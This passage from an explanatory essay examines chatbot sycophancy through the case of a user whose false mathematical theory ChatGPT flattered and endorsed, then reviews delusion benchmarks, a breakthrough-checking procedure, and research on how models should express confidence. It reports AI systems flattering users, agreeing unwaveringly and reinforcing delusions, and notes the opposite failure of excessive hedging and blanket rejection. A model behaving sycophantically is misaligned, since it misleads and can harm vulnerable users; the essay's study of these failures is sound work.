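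Another cause is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to like answers that praise them. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update shortly before Brooks asked about pi. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. The tools classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how unique Brooks was.

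Starting a new chat with the same chatbot may not remove these influences. ChatGPT had recently gained a memory feature, on by default, that carried over information from earlier chats.

### Asking Gemini afresh

Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, it answered that he would be a modern-day Einstein if chronoarithmics were viable. The answer didn't address how likely the theory was to be true, but Brooks could easily have taken it as an endorsement.

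On 24 May Brooks realised that his earlier questions had been leading. He opened a new chat with Gemini, presented the theory as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then passed messages between the two chatbots for about half an hour, until ChatGPT wrote that the theory was fake.

Gemini probably succeeded because it lacked the conversation history and was asked a neutral question, not because it was a better model. The Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where they entered the conversation.

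A fresh model's answer is therefore better evidence, but not conclusive. Suppose a fresh model endorses 70% of true breakthroughs and 5% of false ones, and one claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is true. Its endorsement then raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.1% to only about 1.4%, and its rejection lowers that probability to about 0.03%.

Gemini was also judging only a description of what the theory could supposedly do, so its answer mostly reflected how rarely such claims turn out to be true. That justified great doubt about chronoarithmics. But a model given only a one-line description of the unit distance result in 2025 might have dismissed it too, since most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true.

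### A procedure for checking a breakthrough

The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns the fresh-model check into a procedure for people in this position:

1. Give a written summary and the evidence to a leading model that has not discussed the idea, preferably from a new account and otherwise with memory and personalisation off. Decide beforehand how much its answer will count. The prompt doesn't reveal whose idea it is. It asks whether the work is valid, novel and mathematically correct, and whether the author may have been fooled. It also asks the model to keep several hypotheses in play and give each a probability.
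2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Pure mathematics needs a different check.
3. Write the shortest clear version, link to the evidence and ask people for feedback.

The post also advises against taking the criticism back to the original chatbot, which may argue it away. Brooks did take it back, and ChatGPT at first insisted it was right. He broke out of the false belief by passing ChatGPT's rebuttals to Gemini. But eggsyntax warns that a fresh model may also start to agree once a long discussion reveals what the user wants to hear.

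One commenter thought that anyone doing meaningful research with a language model would probably see that such models can't produce or verify new ideas. The author replied that this was too strong, and that real breakthroughs can't be ruled out in advance even though the typical claim is false. The starting probability should be low but not zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

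Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that the second step excludes legitimate science, such as explaining existing data. The author largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse to skip testing.

The first step also depends heavily on the model. A commenter tried the prompt on an essay arguing that ageing is largely a result of the body's defences against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay masterful. GPT-5 Thinking gave a 55% probability to these defences being a major cause of ageing, 40% to a weaker version and 5% to the thesis being largely wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the essay 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty. The prompt's author dropped Gemini from the recommended models because its answers were too flattering even with this prompt. The check is weakest with models like this, which rarely reject an idea.

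### OpenAI's answer and the lawsuit

When Brooks complained to OpenAI, a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". The company later told Milton that Brooks's experience was heartbreaking and that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. It also says that changes to GPT-5, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut improper responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%.

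Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. He alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic and released GPT-4o, the model he used, without adequate testing. He is seeking damages, warning labels and an independent monitor. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. Tech Justice Law, the group representing Brooks, announced three more lawsuits against the company that October.

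### How later models respond

Most tests of later models use people in a mental health crisis, so they only partly resemble a conversation about a false theory. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, a researcher played a man who gradually became convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The team sent five models test messages, such as a claim to have special status in the simulation, either with no earlier conversation or after the first 50 or all 116 turns of this one. Raters who didn't know which model had replied scored each answer from 0 to 3 for risk (such as accepting or adding to the delusion) and for safety (such as challenging it).

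| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safer and slightly less risky |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more cautious when given the same history, which shows that long conversations don't have to make a model more agreeable. The team collected only one answer per model for each combination of history and message, but the gap between the two groups is large.

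*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported being harmed, some of whom Brooks helped the researchers find. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study of such logs, describes a user who developed spin-off theories while the chatbot compared the user to geniuses. *DelusionEval* replayed up to 20 messages at a time and had each model write the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The older GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 32.3%, so newer models did not always do better. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about four percentage points. Another model judged the replies and matched human labels only 78% of the time, so small differences between rates are unreliable.

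A model can identify signs of psychosis in a user without giving useful advice. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user developing psychosis. By day 6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had described the situation in clinical terms, and by day 7 they advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 also identified the problem, on days 7 and 14, but never gave that advice. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never identified it.

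Scores also depend on the simulated user. The Decoder reports that on Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test with a suggestible user, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly on that test but well in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), which used different characters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since all these tests.

A model could do well on any of them by rejecting every grand theory, including the correct ones. To test whether models can tell the two apart, researchers would need to mix false theories with real discoveries made after the models' training, present both in equally enthusiastic conversations, and ask how likely each is to be true. A well-calibrated model would give a false theory the same low probability after 300 hours of enthusiasm as in the first message, unless the user had produced new evidence.

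## How a model should word its confidence in a cross-field claim

When Brooks asked whether his theory could all be a hallucination, ChatGPT could have told him which parts were established mathematics, which parts it had made up, and how to test the rest. To do this, a model must estimate its own accuracy well and also word its confidence clearly, because readers can misunderstand even a well-calibrated probability. The developers' rules describe honesty about uncertainty mostly in general terms, but studies of readers give more specific guidance.

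### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

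According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction, and context alone can override them. For example, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear. By the same logic, a user who is excitedly developing a theory might seem to be asking for fewer caveats. The rules against lying and sycophancy were stronger, because a user could override them only explicitly. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), guidelines were still weak defaults in the October 2026 version.

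An August 2026 change recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* may be the closest OpenAI has come to a rule for speculative claims. It clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That would apply to a user's false theory, but less clearly to a link the model proposes itself. OpenAI's note on the October version, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention novel claims. It does mention judgement in unfamiliar situations and the removal of most detailed style guidance, so models probably have a lot of freedom in how they flag a new idea.

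OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking doesn't determine whether a model should mention a claim it considers 38% likely. If a hedged right answer scores 1, silence 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1, the model should stay silent about anything below 50%. If a hedged wrong answer scores −0.2 instead, the model should mention anything above about 17%. The smaller penalty seems better for hypotheses, since scientists expect many of them to fail.

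Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How readers interpret hedges and numbers

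In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed on the sentence, but when he asked what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, defines terms such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that members of the public in 24 countries read these terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range next to the term reduced the error. If readers treat a model's hedges in the same way, they will overestimate the chances of the typical cross-field claim. A model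 might call a link "very unlikely" and mean 5%, while the reader takes it to mean 20% or 30%.

Readers also overestimate models that don't hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since surpassed by much stronger models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A detailed analogy is a long explanation, so readers may trust it for its length alone.

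A hedge can reduce misplaced trust, or it can merely make people use the model less. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and a reader accepts 90% of each:

| Reader's response to hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| A hedge on every answer halves acceptance | 27 | 18 | 60% |
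| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 48 | 18 | 73% |

Hedging every answer protects the reader from half of the errors but also makes them lose half of the right answers. To do better, the model needs some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In the best-known experiment on this question, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the AI's answers but made their own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Medical questions with known answers are easier to check than a new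 link between fields, so hedges on cross-field claims might change how much people use the model without helping them judge the claims.

### Four kinds of warning

A *single probability* is the easiest kind of warning to score, and it lets the reader weigh the claim's chance of being true against the effort of testing it. Its main fault is that it doesn't show why the claim is doubtful. A claim can have a 38% chance of being true because nobody has confirmed a fact in the source field, or because the facts in both fields are certain but the mapping between them is weak. A phone call to a specialist might resolve the first doubt, but the second may need an experiment. A number also looks more precise than the judgment behind it, and it means little if the claim is too vague to be shown false.

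A *hedge in words* fits into an ordinary sentence and can apply to exactly the part that is in doubt. It also avoids false precision, since a model that can't tell 35% from 45% can write "probably not". But hedges don't combine the way probabilities do. If an argument has four steps that each "probably" hold, and "probably" means 70%, the whole argument has a 24% chance of holding, yet a reader who has seen "probably" four times is likely to think the conclusion is probable.

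*Labels for each part* show an overseer what to check. In the four-part split from the start, the two facts could be labelled "established" and the mapping "conjecture". Kosmos could have labelled its synthesis statements with very little extra work, which would have alerted readers to the type of statement that held up only 58% of the time. But readers may average the parts' probabilities when they should multiply them. An argument with three established parts and one conjecture then looks mostly established, even though it is no stronger than the conjecture. The labels can also be wrong, because a model that mistakes a mapping for a fact will label it "established".

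A *named test that would refute the claim* is useful even if the model's confidence is worthless. The encryption-key test would have been more useful to Brooks than any estimate from ChatGPT. Asking for a test also forces the model to make a vague claim specific. But some interpretations of the past have no decisive test, and others have one that nobody can afford. A model can also propose a test that most false claims would pass, so it should estimate how often a false claim would pass.

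When someone might act on a claim, it is most useful to give a probability and a test. Labels on the parts of the claim help when different people have to check different parts. For a passing remark, words such as "probably" are enough. When no test exists, the labels matter most, because they still let the reader see how much of the claim is interpretation.

### Matching hedges to probabilities

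A model that has to use words can at least choose them systematically. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a system that rewrites an answer so that it sounds about as confident as it should:

1. Three small language models stand in for readers, and each rates three times how confident the answer sounds. The average gives the typical interpretation, and the spread shows how much readers would disagree.
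2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects the average.
3. The system searches a prepared list for hedges that readers would interpret with about the corrected average and the same spread.
4. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer using those hedges.

The correction in the second step is called Platt scaling. It multiplies the log-odds of the average rating by one number and adds another. With invented values of 0.5 and −0.7, an answer that sounds 90% certain becomes one that sounds 60% certain, and 60% becomes 38%. The answers stay in the same order, so the correction improves calibration without improving discrimination.

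The system can also take its starting confidence from the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answers, rather than from their wording. Another option, called semantic uncertainty, is to ask the model the same question 20 times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If 14 of them agree, the starting confidence is 70%.

Yeh and colleagues tested the system on answers from GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-31B, all well behind today's best models. The three question sets were multiple-choice questions from many subjects, reading comprehension, and questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted the correction on each set and applied it to all three. The table averages the drops in calibration error they reported.

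| Starting signal | Same question set | Different question set |
|---|---|---|
| How confident the wording sounds | 40% | 26% |
| Probability of the words | 47% | 45% |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 51% | 44% |

All three signals still helped on unfamiliar question sets, but the benefit from wording fell the most. Yeh and colleagues conclude that agreement among answers transfers best to new questions, although the probability of the words did at least as well on these averages. Just telling a model to hedge worked much less well than the full system.

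These question sets all have known answers and differ from each other much less than acoustics differs from spectroscopy. According to Yeh and colleagues, a correction learned on one set can work on another if the model errs in the same direction on both. If models are overconfident about cross-field claims, as they tend to be on hard questions, a borrowed correction would probably rightly lower their confidence, but by the wrong amount. Agreement among answers is a riskier signal here, because 20 answers can share one faulty mapping. The researchers compared their simulated readers with human ratings but did not test whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers.

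They also propose a score, faithfulness divergence, for how badly an answer's wording misleads. It measures how far readers' beliefs have to shift when they learn the truth, and gives the shift more weight if readers agreed on what the wording meant. The score averaged 2.93 on one group of wrong answers that sounded confident to all the simulated readers, and 0.49 on wrong answers the readers disagreed about.

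Lower scores are better, but this is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and readers agree closely on how certain its wording sounds (a concentration of 20, in the paper's terms), wording that sounds 90% certain has an expected score of about 0.46, compared with about 0.29 for wording that sounds 75% certain. Developers could use the score to find dangerously confident mistakes, but a model trained to minimise it would learn to hedge too much.

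### Claims no stronger than their evidence

The wording of a claim determines how much it asserts. "Vorinostat treats liver fibrosis" and "vorinostat reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue" are different claims, and no hedge makes them equivalent. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* proposes that a scientific claim should be no stronger than its evidence supports, and that its author should also name the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. For vorinostat, the author would state the tissue result and add that nobody has shown a benefit in patients.

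The proposal allows four remedies for a claim that goes beyond its evidence: collecting more evidence, weakening the claim, narrowing the conditions it covers, or changing its status, for example from "is" to "may be". Under the proposal, the model should also make the strongest claim the evidence supports, so it should not retreat to "may be relevant" when an experiment supports something more definite.

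For cross-field claims, the proposal's weak point is that it lets each field set the standard for what the evidence supports, and the two fields may have different standards. A physicist might accept matching equations as good evidence that a method will transfer, while a doctor would want data from patients. The proposal is also purely conceptual, so we don't yet know whether people or models could apply it consistently.

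### One claim written three ways

The idea of using groundwater software to predict how a cancer drug spreads from an implant makes a good test case. A model could present it like this:

> Groundwater software solves the problem of predicting how a drug spreads from an implant. Pollutants and drugs follow the same equations, so decades of field testing apply directly to human tissue, and doctors can use the software to set doses.

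The equations do have a lot in common. But the testing was all done on soil and rock, and the step to setting doses has no evidence behind it. Adding caution everywhere produces this:

> Groundwater and human tissue may have interesting parallels. Tools from one field could help researchers understand the other, although the two differ in important ways and more research is needed.

Nobody could object to this version, because no result would contradict it. It doesn't mention what the tools would predict or which differences matter, so neither a hydrologist nor a cancer specialist has anything to check. A more useful version might read as follows, with invented probabilities:

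> I think there's about a 30% chance that groundwater software can predict the amount of drug at different distances from an implant more accurately than a simple diffusion model. The software is known to handle substances that spread, stick to soil and break down. Drugs are known to spread through tissue, stick to it and break down too, but blood vessels also carry some of the drug away. My conjecture is that the software can treat this loss as extra breakdown at the same rate everywhere. This could easily fail in tumours, where the blood supply is often uneven. I give the conjecture a 60% chance of being close enough and, if it is, the software a 50% chance of beating the simpler model. These are rough judgments, because I know of no track record for transfers like this one. The easiest test is to fit both models to published measurements from one animal experiment and see which better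 predicts another. If the simpler model does, this version of the idea has failed. Even a success would not show that the software is safe for setting doses.

This version puts the probability first because a reader who meets it after three paragraphs of explanation may already be too confident. It uses the first person, which worked better than impersonal hedging in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The 30% is 0.6 × 0.5, so a cancer specialist who thinks the conjecture has a 20% chance of being right can replace the 0.6 with 0.2 and get 10%. The calculation leaves out the small chance that the software wins even though the conjecture is wrong.

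The conjecture also makes an easily checked prediction. If a flat implant releases the drug steadily and the loss is the same everywhere, the concentration should keep halving over equal distances. If it halves over the first millimetre but takes three more to halve again, the simplest version of the mapping is wrong.

The disadvantage of the useful version is that it is several times as long as the others, and few people want a page of qualifications on every answer. OpenAI's release notes for a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a model it has since replaced, list fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements. In conversation, the first paragraph and the test would often be enough, and the model could give the rest on request.

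### Whether warnings discourage good ideas

Whether an idea is likely to be right and whether it is worth testing are separate judgments. Some good ideas looked unlikely at first, and a model that had given them a 10% chance might have persuaded people to ignore them. A test is worth running when the chance of success times the benefit is greater than the effort required. A 5% chance of saving 1,000 days of work justifies a test that takes up to 50 days, while a 90% chance of saving two days doesn't justify a test that takes three. OpenAI's model introduced the crucial idea of its unit distance proof only as an optimistic supposition, but pursued it anyway.

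In practice, people don't fully separate the two judgments. The grant evaluators described earlier gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and other evaluators responded more to criticism than to praise. Readers could therefore treat a low probability as a rejection and leave some good ideas untested. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't prevent this.

Probabilities also help an overseer choose which links to test when there isn't money to test them all. Suppose 8 of 100 proposed links are true and there is money for 12 tests. If the model describes every link with the same enthusiasm, the overseer has to choose at random and will find one true link on average. If instead the model gives 25% to 20 of the links and about 4% to the other 80, and is well calibrated, then 5 of the 20 and 3 of the 80 are true. Testing 12 of the 20 finds three true links on average. Even the best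 links are only 25% likely to be true, so a rule against mentioning unlikely ideas would have removed all of them.

A model can make a low probability less discouraging by also stating what the test would require and the benefit of success. It should be specific about both, since ChatGPT also told Brooks that his work was valuable. For the implant idea, the test needs only published data and perhaps a few days of work, so it could be worth running even if the chance of success were 3% instead of 30%.
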